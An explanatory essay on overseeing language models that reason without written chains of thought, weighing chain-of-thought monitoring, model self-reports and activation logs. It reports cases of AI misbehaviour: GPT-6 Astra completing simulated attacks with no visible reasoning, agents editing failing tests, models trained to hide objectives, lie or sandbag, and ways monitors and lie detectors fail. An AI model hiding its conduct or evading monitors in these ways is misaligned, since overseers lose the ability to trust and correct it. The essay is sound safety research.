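That makes eight steps from four layers. With *a* layers before the loop, *b* inside it and *c* after it, and a loop that runs *r* times, one pass takes *a* + *r* × *b* + *c* steps, here 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8. Writing *k* tokens before the answer multiplies the total by *k* + 1, as in an ordinary Transformer.

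| Design, with four layers | Steps before the answer, no written token | Steps before the answer, one written token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 4 | 8 |
| Final vector fed back once | 8 | 12 |
| Layers 2 and 3 run three times | 8 | 16 |

In this example, the ordinary model has to write a word before it can do what the looped model does without writing anything. A loop that runs a set number of times raises the limit on unwritten steps but does not remove it. A model that can feed its vectors back any number of times has no fixed limit, and its architecture never requires it to produce text.

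By the same arithmetic, the architecture guarantees little text even without a loop. Suppose a task takes 1,000 dependent steps. A model that can do 100 steps per pass needs at least ten passes, so it must write at least nine tokens, about half a sentence, before its answer. At 200 steps per pass, the minimum falls to five passes and four tokens. Real chains of thought are far longer, partly because models average less than one useful step per layer and partly because training has taught them to reason at length in ordinary prose. Korbak and colleagues are right that long serial reasoning must pass through the text, but it requires much less text than monitors usually read.

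Astral Codex Ten also explains why developers don't loop a model indefinitely. Repeating a layer reuses the same connection strengths, which gives the model longer to use the knowledge it has, whereas a new layer also adds room for more knowledge. Each repetition uses computation, so a developer with a fixed amount of it has to choose between more repetitions and more written tokens. Training is harder too, because models learn to reason in words partly from reasoning that people wrote down, and no comparable supply of examples exists for reasoning in vectors.

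### What is known of GPT-6 Astra's design

OpenAI has said less publicly about Astra's architecture than others have reported. Astral Codex Ten discusses a remark by Pachocki that the "depth of the computation graph" is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This depth, which is what the table counts, is the longest series of dependent steps in a forward pass. The claim that Astra gets its depth from a loop comes from the press, and on 5 December 2026 draganover still described it as "reportedly" a looped Transformer. Astral Codex Ten treats the loop as established and supposes, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 120 layers and that Astra's depth is 180. Both figures are guesses, because OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's layer count.

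As Astral Codex Ten reconstructs it, the argument behind Pachocki's remark is that a loop poses no special danger. Developers have added layers to their models for years, and each layer gave the model another unwritten step. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and hardly anyone objected. A model that loops to a depth of 180 takes as many unwritten steps as one with 180 separate layers, so an overseer should care about the depth, not how the developer achieved it. On this account, Astra is still a long way from a model that reasons in vectors until it has finished.

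The argument rebuts the claim that a loop is dangerous in itself. It is less reassuring about Astra, because depth only partly determines how much a model can do without writing. AISI's figure rose more than sixfold in a model whose depth is at most double that of one released in 2023. The figure is in human minutes and depth is in layers, and nobody knows how one should grow with the other. Still, unwritten reasoning can grow quickly while a developer keeps within a modest limit on depth, so the limit gives overseers little assurance.

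Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report changes of this kind. Tomek Korbak, who led that paper and was working at OpenAI when Astra came out, wrote that the trend worried him deeply. He said chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now" (quoted in The Stack).

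Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a more direct measurement. It wants independently verified reports on whether a new method raises a model's capability without a chain of thought by more than expected from its general progress. This would avoid the dispute over loops. If Astra's unwritten reasoning had improved only as much as its other abilities, OpenAI's comparison with ordinary added layers would look sound. If it had improved much more, the architecture or some other new method would need explaining, whatever the model's depth. A company would also not have to publish its design.

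OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's model card that the model is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. Since the comparison holds length roughly constant, the decline can't be due only to Astra writing less. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技, so a loop in Astra could explain at most part of the trend.

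Financial Express reports that Astra was at the highest reasoning settings when it completed simulated attacks with tool calls and no chain of thought. Those settings allow the model to write at length, so a shortage of allotted tokens doesn't explain the missing chain of thought. The runs don't show that Astra worked out a whole attack in a single forward pass, since it could carry its reasoning forward in the text of its tool calls. OpenAI chose the conditions to make monitoring difficult, and the runs don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

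## The case for asking the model

GPT-6 Astra left no chain of thought to read when it completed simulated attacks through tool calls alone, but it could still have answered questions about what it had done. The case for asking doesn't require those answers to make up for the missing reasoning. The coding agent that edited a failing test may be unable to describe the computation behind the edit. But if it answers "I changed the test" more often when it has changed the test than when it hasn't, that answer is evidence that it made the change.

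### What admissions and silence are worth

Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task, and an overseer asks after each episode whether it did. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 violations. If the agent admits 80% of them and falsely admits a violation in 1% of the clean episodes, the overseer receives 80 true admissions and 999 false ones. An admission therefore raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to about 7.4%. The agent admits nothing in the other 98,921 episodes, and 20 of those contain a violation, so the probability falls to about 0.02% when the agent doesn't admit one.

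In general, if *a* is the share of violations that the agent admits and *f* is the share of clean episodes in which it falsely admits one:

odds after an admission = odds before × *a* ÷ *f*

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

In the example, an admission multiplies the odds of a violation by 80, and silence divides them by about five. More than nine in ten admissions are still false, so nobody should punish or shut down an agent based on an admission alone. Admissions are useful for deciding which episodes to review. An overseer who reviews the 1,079 episodes with admissions finds 80 violations, compared with about one in the same number of episodes chosen at random.

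If the agent admits only 5% of its violations, its silence lowers the overseer's estimate of the probability of a violation only from 0.1% to about 0.096%. Its admissions could still be valuable. If it falsely admits a violation in only 1 of 10,000 clean episodes, about a third of its admissions are true, although its silence remains as uninformative as before. Overseers therefore have to assess admissions and silence separately. Informative admissions help someone choose which episodes to investigate, but a developer who argues that a model is safe because it denied wrongdoing needs its silence to be informative.

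A model can also hide more by omission than by denial. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The coding agent could answer an open question about its work by describing the code it wrote and leaving out the edited test. A yes-or-no question partly solves this problem, because the agent then has to admit the edit, lie about it or visibly avoid answering.

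### Rewarding an honest report separately from the task

In December 2025 OpenAI described a training method called confessions, which tries to remove a model's incentive to make itself look good in self-reports. After the model answers, another message asks it to report how well it complied with its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If the coding agent passes its task by editing the test, it keeps whatever reward that earned and gets a further reward for admitting the edit.

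OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and then tested it in situations meant to make it invent facts, disobey instructions, scheme or reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Averaged over the tests, the chance that it misbehaved and then failed to confess was 4.4%.

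That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. A 4.4% miss rate means that the model conceals 11% of its violations if it misbehaves in 40% of runs, but 44% if it misbehaves in 10%. The figure also leaves out false confessions, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate the two formulas above.

The model is asked to confess after it has written its chain of thought, so some confessions may repeat what it wrote there. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would work on a model that had written no chain of thought. The method is also limited by the judge, which can reward only the honesty it can detect.

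*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from the same month by Guan and colleagues, tested follow-up questions. The researchers questioned a model after it had finished and gave the monitor the chain of thought it wrote while answering those questions. This improved monitorability, so a question can bring out information missing from the original reasoning. But the new evidence was also a chain of thought. The method could help with a reasoning model that does one step without writing out its reasoning but can be made to reason about that step in text later. It offers less for a model that never reasons in text.

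### Training a model to disclose a hidden objective

A better test would use a model that isn't a reasoning model. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used GPT-4.1, which answers without a chain of thought unless prompted to write one. For the training data, they wrote 385 high-school-level questions unrelated to secrets or misconduct, and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The training covers both the answer and the reply, so the model learns to give some false answers and to admit them when asked.

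The researchers then gave the model four tasks of 20 to 150 turns each. In one, it had to book travel for a group of visitors. The system prompt, which contains instructions that the user doesn't see, also told it to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more, and to keep this secret. In another, it secretly shared a user's location with an outside email address. The researchers ran each task 20 times with a hidden objective and 20 times without, and asked the model each question ten times per run.

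Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. Afterwards it scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real cases found with the share of admissions that are true. It made false admissions in at most 1% of trials. A second copy of GPT-4.1, acting as a monitor, read the transcripts without the system prompt and detected nothing in three of the four tasks. The comparison favours asking the model, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose objectives that a monitor would find hard to see. Still, in this case the model's answers revealed information that its visible actions did not.

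The two tasks just described gave the model a private scratchpad for reasoning. The other two, in which it posed as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address or pass on a suspicious link, did not. Detection worked in all four, so the scratchpad wasn't necessary. But the model's hidden objective was in the system prompt, which was still in its input when it was questioned. The model carried out its objective in 45% to 100% of runs, and Li and colleagues found that its admissions tracked what it had been told to do rather than whether it had done it. The admissions show that training can overcome an instruction to keep a text secret, but an agent that forms an aim in its activations has no such text to disclose.

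Two follow-up experiments make it less likely that the model had merely learned a phrase. When the researchers trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers already filled in, the effect on hidden objectives largely disappeared. The model apparently had to learn to make the mistakes it admitted. The other experiment used hard questions that GPT-4.1 confidently gets wrong. Training the model to call its answers false, which they were, had little effect on its later honesty about objectives, but training it to call them true, as it believed, restored much of the effect. This fits the idea that the method teaches a model to report its beliefs.

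The trained model also followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's request, in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Since secrecy was a system instruction too, some of the admissions may have come from weaker obedience. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was unlikely to be the main cause.

### How to word the question

Li and colleagues got their best results by asking directly about a hidden objective, and their worst by asking about harm. Some of the objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful. The researchers also suspect that ordinary safety training makes models reluctant to apply words like "unsafe" to themselves. Multiple-choice questions often worked better than open ones, and once a model had admitted something in answer to a closed question, it was easier to get details.

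*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives a further reason to ask about acts instead of wrongdoing. Its tasks are machine-learning problems with planted shortcuts that an agent can use or ignore. In 59.3% of the 681 runs that two judges both labelled as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method in its own prose. In 42.7% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Such an agent might truthfully answer "yes" if asked whether it had used the shortcut and "no" if asked whether it had cheated. The agents volunteered their remarks, so a direct question might have produced more. The percentages cover only runs with a hack, so they don't show how often agents make similar remarks in clean runs.

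### Reporting what a model tends to do

The methods so far ask about a particular conversation that the model can read. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model in a fresh conversation whether it had any unusual habits, so it had no transcript of its own misconduct to consult. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, group with non-reasoning models.

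Researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making spelling errors only when asked to correct spelling. They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that works with any of the copies. With the adapter attached, a copy describes its own behaviour when asked. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

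Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on behaviours it had not seen, using AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden faults and were trained against disclosing them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the fault in 59% of attempts. The next-best method reached 53%, and the best method that examined a model's internals reached 44%. The investigator could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right, so the 59% is not the share of reports that are true.

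False reports are the method's main weakness. On a model with none of the trained behaviours, the adapter tends to produce descriptions of behaviours from its own training set. In one test, the researchers applied it to two models that UK AISI had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. These models described sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. The signal is weak, but in the original study ten other methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably.

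Another model had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI outputs during training, or to act as if it had. It reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never reported trying to get high scores, the aim that connected them, so a model can apparently report many behaviours that stem from a hidden goal without reporting the goal.

The results are good evidence that a model's answers can draw on what training stored in its weights without written reasoning. Much smaller adapters also worked. In Qwen3-14B, adding a single vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, which suggests the information was already in a form the model could use. But the reports only describe tendencies. If an agent with a known tendency to edit tests fails to finish a particular task, the adapter can't show its developer whether that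 tendency was the cause.

### Tests with reasoning switched off

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, came closer to studying single episodes. They tested Claude models in five situations that led them to say false things, with reasoning disabled by default. In one situation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions with only a letter. It answered correctly when the question was neutral and incorrectly when the user mentioned, for instance, wanting to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password. In another, the researchers trained Claude to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. Claude could also follow new instructions in the same cipher, which shows that it could decode them.

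Training on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it further, to 65%. The researchers also showed models their own statements and asked whether the statements were truthful. The AUROC was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen lie received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of the model with honesty training reached 0.88.

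Asking therefore produces useful information even with reasoning switched off, but a model in that mode may still write out its working in the answer. In one of the five situations, the prompt asked the model to include its reasoning in its answers to mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues had trained Claude to do badly on these problems unless the prompt contained a password. They then had the model write the next message in the conversation as if it were the user. This simulated user pointed out an error in 77% of the wrong solutions and 40% of the correct ones. The model could have found the errors by rereading the written solution, as another competent reader could.

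The table applies three of these measured rates to an overseer who starts with a probability of 0.1%, as in the earlier example. The 97% for Li and colleagues is the rate their F1 score implies if false admissions occur in 1% of trials.

| Test | Admissions in real cases | Admissions in other cases | Probability after an admission | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, hidden objectives | about 97% | 1% | 8.9% | 0.003% |
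| Wang and colleagues, wrong solutions | 77% | 40% | 0.19% | 0.04% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, sandbagging | 33% | 15.8% | 0.21% | 0.08% |

The wide gap between the first row and the others could have more than one cause, since the questions, models and faults all differ. One possibility is that only in the first row was the answer written in the model's prompt. The gap is also less certain than it looks. With 20 clean runs per task, Li and colleagues couldn't distinguish a false-admission rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, and at 0.1% nearly half of all admissions would be true.

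In the second row, the simulated user criticised so many correct solutions that criticism meant little, but the absence of criticism cut the probability by more than half. The main fault in this model's self-reports was too many false admissions, whereas the usual worry is that models will deny too much.

None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for a model like Astra, in which the model does a long task without written reasoning, commits a violation that the prompt and transcript don't reveal, and is then asked about that particular episode.

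### Flagging misconduct as it happens

An admission after an attack may come too late to prevent harm. In 2026, researchers tested whether reasoning models would report themselves during a task. They gave the models one tool for sending a report to an AI monitor, another for alerting a human, and tools for switching each monitor off. Some tasks were mathematics or science problems with a planted hint or supposedly leaked answer. Others asked for a personal recommendation and included facts about the user, such as age, that might bias it. GPT-5 then read the whole session and judged whether the model should have made a report.

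The instructions asked the models to report any misbehaviour in their chains of thought. When reporting carried no reward or penalty, they filed about 16 reports for every 100 cases that called for one. Requiring them to use at least one of the tools raised this to about 87, and telling them that their evaluation depended on it raised it to about 147. These counts include reports about clean sessions. Under the requirement, gpt-oss-120b reported at a rate of about 72%, although only about 57% of cases called for a report.

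Almost all the extra reports were of minor misconduct. No model reported any high-severity case, and reports of medium-severity cases stayed close to zero. When the models could choose among an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human reviewers, they mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead.

The tests used models that wrote a chain of thought, so they can't show how a model without one would behave. But they show why the 80% in the opening example could mislead. An agent might admit nearly all of its trivial violations and none of its serious ones. Its average admission rate would look reassuring, but its silence would give no information about whether it had committed a serious one.

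### A model with a reason to conceal

The main objection to asking is that a model with a reason to hide its conduct has the same reason to hide it when asked. Overseers would therefore get confessions from careless models but not from scheming ones, which are the most dangerous.

Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI built models that behave this way by training 13 reasoning models to act on a hidden belief or policy and deny it when asked. One model believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate into French, it chooses feminine endings. When the user asks whether it knows her gender, it writes in its chain of thought that it should deny this, then says it has no information.

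A judge that read the chains of thought detected such lies with a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when researchers prompted the underlying models to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The judge had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their chains of thought. The result still supports people who would rely on written reasoning, because the only method that worked well on the models trained to lie can't be used on a model that writes no chain of thought.

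Defenders can reply that a method doesn't have to catch every liar to be worth using. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds a moderate signal to an overseer's other tools. The strong hope is that it supports a confident claim, such as that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but the weak one remains plausible. The same distinction applies to self-reports. Admissions can add a useful signal even if the most dangerous models never make any, but the strong hope requires the absence of an admission to be evidence that the model has nothing to admit.

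A second reply, based on confessions, is that training can make honesty the easiest way to earn a reward. A model that cheats because cheating scores well gains nothing by lying in a report that is rewarded only for honesty. This reply applies to much ordinary reward hacking, but not to a model that values some later result more than its score on the report, and the objection is mainly about such models.

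Concealment may also be hard to maintain, because it has to hold up however anyone phrases the question and whatever further training the developer applies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models whose developers had trained them to censor certain topics. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score on those topics rose from 15.3% to 82.6% when the researchers replaced the usual chat format with next-token prompts. The AuditBench models had also learned not to confess, but the adapter drew correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 at least some of the time.

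Other results suggest that defenders shouldn't expect too much from training a model to confess. In the same study of censorship, fine-tuning for confession detected lies in two Qwen models with a balanced accuracy of only 61% to 63%, compared with 80% to 86% for fine-tuning for classification. Li and colleagues acknowledge that telling GPT-4.1 to keep a secret may have given it only a weak incentive to do so, and that objectives acquired in training may be harder to draw out.

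They also found that a forced admission isn't necessarily honest. When they began Claude Sonnet 4's reply with words that presupposed a secret objective, it revealed every detail of its real one. When the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, the model mentioned that story in 97% to 100% of trials. GPT-4.1, after their honesty training, mentioned it in 10% to 32%.

A model may also fail to report what it is doing because it doesn't know. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. Such a model would sincerely deny having those goals, and training it to be more honest would not make its denials more informative.

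## The case that asking reduces to recording internal thought

An overseer who has only a model's sincere denial can't tell whether it is mistaken. To find out, the overseer would have to compare the denial with what is happening inside the model. People who prefer to record and decode activations can turn this into a general argument against asking:

1. A self-report is evidence about an internal state only if it tracks that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
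2. An overseer can learn whether a report tracks the state only by comparing the two.
3. An overseer who can compare them already has a record of the state, and so doesn't need the report.

If all three premises are true, every self-report is either unverified or redundant, and developers should put their effort into the record.

### Reports that are true by accident

A model's self-report can be true without giving an overseer any evidence about the model's internals. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. A network with a different architecture would presumably make the same claim if it were trained the same way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls the missing condition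 grounding, which requires the report to depend causally on the internal property, so that changing the property would change the report.

Suppose the coding agent says it edited the failing test because the program looked too hard to fix. Agents that edit tests may often do so for this reason, so the explanation may well be true. But if the agent would have said the same thing after editing the test out of habit, the overseer has learned nothing about this edit that they couldn't have guessed.

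A report can be evidence of a state that didn't cause it. If an urgent prompt makes an agent hurry and also makes it say "I was in a hurry", the statement is fair evidence of hurry, but it stops being so when the agent hurries for a reason that isn't in the prompt. With that qualification, the premise that a useful report must track internal state holds for reports about reasons and states, but not for reports about acts. An agent that rereads its own transcript and truthfully says "I changed the test" has given a useful report, whatever its internal state.

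### Testing reports against choices

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested reports about an internal state without reading the state. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, such as noise and price. He picks the machine with the higher value of

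p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where each x is an attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 and each p is the weight he gives it. The researchers drew the weights at random, so common sense about washing machines doesn't reveal them. They trained a language model from the Qwen3 family to make the characters' choices, but never showed it the weights or trained it to describe them. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weights as numbers.

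The researchers then estimated from the model's choices which weights it was using, and compared these with the weights it stated. Early in training the correlation was only 0.25, although the model already chose well. Later it was 0.83. The researchers could measure this improvement in the accuracy of its reports without reading the model's activations.

This is a counterexample to the claim that only a comparison with the internal state can verify a self-report. It works because the weights affect every choice, so a long series of choices reveals them. There is no such series for a reason that affected only a single edit to a test file.

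Accurate reports don't prove that a model is drawing on the process behind its choices, since it could learn to choose and to describe its choices separately. Atkinson and colleagues tested for this in 64 further models, half of which reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. On a measure where 1 means the two patterns match exactly, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The test requires access to the network but not an understanding of its activations, or even of the report. It compares group averages on one narrow task, so it is far from ready for investigating a single agent.

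Beliefs and intentions are harder to test in this way. Cooney and colleagues, who trained models to hide a belief and deny it, point out that testing a lie detector is circular, because it requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and showing that a model does so is already a form of lie detection. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it may instead have come to believe the sentence or learned it as a reflex.

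Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The summaries show this bias, but not whether the model planned to fool the monitor or had simply picked up a habit. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They expect this to hamper any detector, including asking the model "did you just lie?" The claim that an overseer has to compare a self-report with the internal state it describes is close to right for states such as an intention to deceive.

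### The guarded diamond

An overseer might hope to avoid the comparison by training a model on questions whose answers people can check, then trusting its answers to the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could fail. The title refers to getting a model to report what it knows about the world when the people asking can't see it for themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. But under some of those plans, a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture. The predictor can predict the false picture only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering,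 so in that sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

The developers therefore add a reporter, another part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor has computed and puts it into words. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

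| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | No | Yes |

Training rewards a reporter for matching the labels. In cases people can label correctly, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the translator. Their answers differ only when the picture is fake, which is when the developers need the answer.

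Labelling errors make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 cases and a fake picture fools them in 50, a perfect direct translator disagrees with 50 of the labels and a perfect human simulator with none.

A model that explains its own conduct could go wrong in the same way. If people reward the explanations they find convincing, the model may learn to produce convincing explanations instead of looking for the real one. In the vault, people at least know the right answer in the easy cases, but they may have no easy cases when they judge an agent's reasons. OpenAI's confessions could fail in this way too, wherever the judge can't tell an honest report from a plausible one.

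Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe a coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They don't claim that real models will become human simulators, and they even find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene. The experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned from school-level questions to reveal hidden objectives gives this idea some support, although those objectives were written in its prompt.

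They also looked for ways to favour the direct translator based on how it computes its answers. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, so penalising complexity might count against it. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours, translating them could be even more complex. Penalising computing time looked more promising to them, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. They found ways this might fail as well, and did not settle whether it would work.

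A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains the model under oversight that ranges from poor to good and tells it how good the oversight is each time. In deployment, the developer would ask for the behaviour that fits an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate from the evaluators used in training to one that nobody could supply. It might extrapolate to the truth, or only to what an extremely careful person would believe.

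### What an internal log would hold

If checkable answers can't separate the two reporters, the natural next step is to look at the calculations themselves. An internal log would store the activations at each layer for each token. In a model with 100 layers, 10,000 numbers per layer and 2 bytes per number, one token takes

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 MB

The activations from a 10,000-token session then take up 20 GB. Its text, at about four bytes per token, takes up 40 KB, so the activation log is 500,000 times as large. A company handling a million such sessions a day would produce 20 million GB of activations and 40 GB of text.

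Storing activations is a serious burden, but developers can reduce it. They could keep activations from only some layers, or only from sessions that a monitor has flagged. They may not need to store activations at all, because a Transformer's activations follow from its weights and the text it has processed. A developer who keeps both can run the text through the model again and recover nearly the same activations, using more computation but less storage.

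Reading the log is the harder problem. When a model answers "67" to 17 × 6 − 35 without writing any working, the intermediate result 102 may be somewhere among the million numbers logged for that token. None of them is labelled "102", and the model may represent it by a pattern spread over thousands of them. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues wrote that people looking inside a large language model could recognise some structures but there were quite a lot they couldn't. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

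Someone therefore has to build a tool to decode the log. If the tool describes activations in words, as an activation verbaliser does, it is a reporter like the one in the vault. Its developers will have trained or tested it on cases that people can check, so it too may have learned to produce the descriptions people expect. An overseer who rejects self-reports because nobody has compared them with the internal state also has to ask how anyone validated the decoder.

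The log has a clear advantage over the model's own account because the model can't omit anything from a complete set of activations, and investigators can return to the log when they have better tools. But the third premise is flawed because having the log is very different from understanding it. An overseer can have every number a model computed and still not know why it edited a test.

### What a report adds for someone who has the log

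A report can help such an overseer search. If the agent says it edited the test because the program looked too hard to fix, investigators can look for a pattern of activations that represents difficulty, suppress it, and see whether the agent still edits the test. Barez and colleagues recommend this kind of check. If a model claims an internal feature drove its output, removing that feature should make that output less likely. They add that the report should agree with what other methods find in the activations, stay the same when someone rephrases the question, and express no more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

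These checks treat the report as a hypothesis, which gives the investigators a place to start in 20 GB of numbers. A developer with access to the network could also measure how often a model's reports are right, and a customer with only a chat window could then rely on that figure.

Barez and colleagues still agree with the third view on the most serious questions. They conclude that a self-report alone can't establish that a model has no hidden objective and isn't reasoning deceptively, and that reports are less reliable when a model has strong incentives to mislead. They rate methods that ask the model as highly scalable but not very robust to deception. They give the opposite ratings to research that aims to explain a network's mechanisms completely, which is hard to apply to large models.

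### Planted violations

Overseers can measure how reliably an agent reports its own acts without logging its activations. They arrange for the agent to break a rule where other records show whether it did, then compare its report with those records. Cooney and colleagues accept this kind of evidence for the modest aim of helping to catch bad behaviour. Proof of what the model believed is needed only for confident claims about its beliefs.

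Suppose a developer gives an agent tasks that tempt it to edit a test, and the file histories show 300 edits. When asked, the agent admits 240 of them, or 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 3,000 edits, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. The developer can measure the rate of false admissions from runs of the same tasks in which the agent didn't edit the test. Together, the two rates show how strong the evidence from an admission or a denial is, and the developer can measure both without looking at the model's activations.

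To use these rates on real work, the developer has to assume that the agent admits violations nobody planted as often as planted ones, and makes false admissions as rarely as it did in the tests. More tests of the same kind reduce the margin of error but don't support this transfer assumption. If the agent admits 80% of planted violations and 5% of the others, the developer will greatly overestimate how strongly its silence indicates that it committed no violation.

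The assumption has failed in a related case. The activation-based lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. One detector, which reads a model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to conceal its belief about the user's gender. Some of the trained models kept the same secret, so the way a model acquired a secret apparently affected this detector more than the subject of the secret did. Someone who had tested the detector only on prompted secrets would have overestimated its reliability.

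Further training can also invalidate a measured accuracy rate. In the washing-machine experiment, the accuracy of the reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83 while the choices improved only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.92 on the researchers' measure. Training could presumably lower accuracy too, so a developer would have to repeat the planted tests after each round, even if the agent's work looked much the same.

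Christiano and colleagues considered planting violations in the vault. A trusted person would operate the machinery, tamper with the camera to try to fool other people, and label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one. An ordinary observer thinks of a few others, checks only those, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer and loses reward, so the planted cases favour the direct translator over the simple human simulator.

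But they don't rule out a better simulator that imitates a person patiently checking all 100 weaknesses. It would pass every test a human operator could devise, but fail when the AI used an attack no person could have thought of, such as one based on a property of transistors that humans don't understand.

The transfer assumption is therefore most reasonable for violations that people can think up in advance, by an agent whose situation resembles the tests. Editing a test file and much everyday cheating fit that description. For those acts, asking does not reduce to recording internal thought, because an overseer can measure how well the reports match the facts and then use them without decoding activations. The assumption is much weaker for an agent that recognises the planted cases as tests, or one that misbehaves in ways its overseers haven't imagined. It also offers little help with motives,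 which the file history doesn't record.

### Keeping written reasoning until the log is readable

The Frontier Model Forum's advice amounts to a practical form of the third view. In a brief of 27 January 2026, the Forum recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods (ways of working out what happens inside a network) can provide similar insight. It says these methods might one day replace or outperform chain-of-thought monitoring but don't yet meet that standard. The brief doesn't mention asking the model as a possible replacement.

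Someone who accepts the reduction argument has good reason to keep a model's reasoning readable until activations can be decoded. A developer who gives up readable reasoning sooner is left with a record that nobody can read. Self-reports wouldn't replace what was lost, at least for motives and hidden goals, because overseers would have no good way to validate them.

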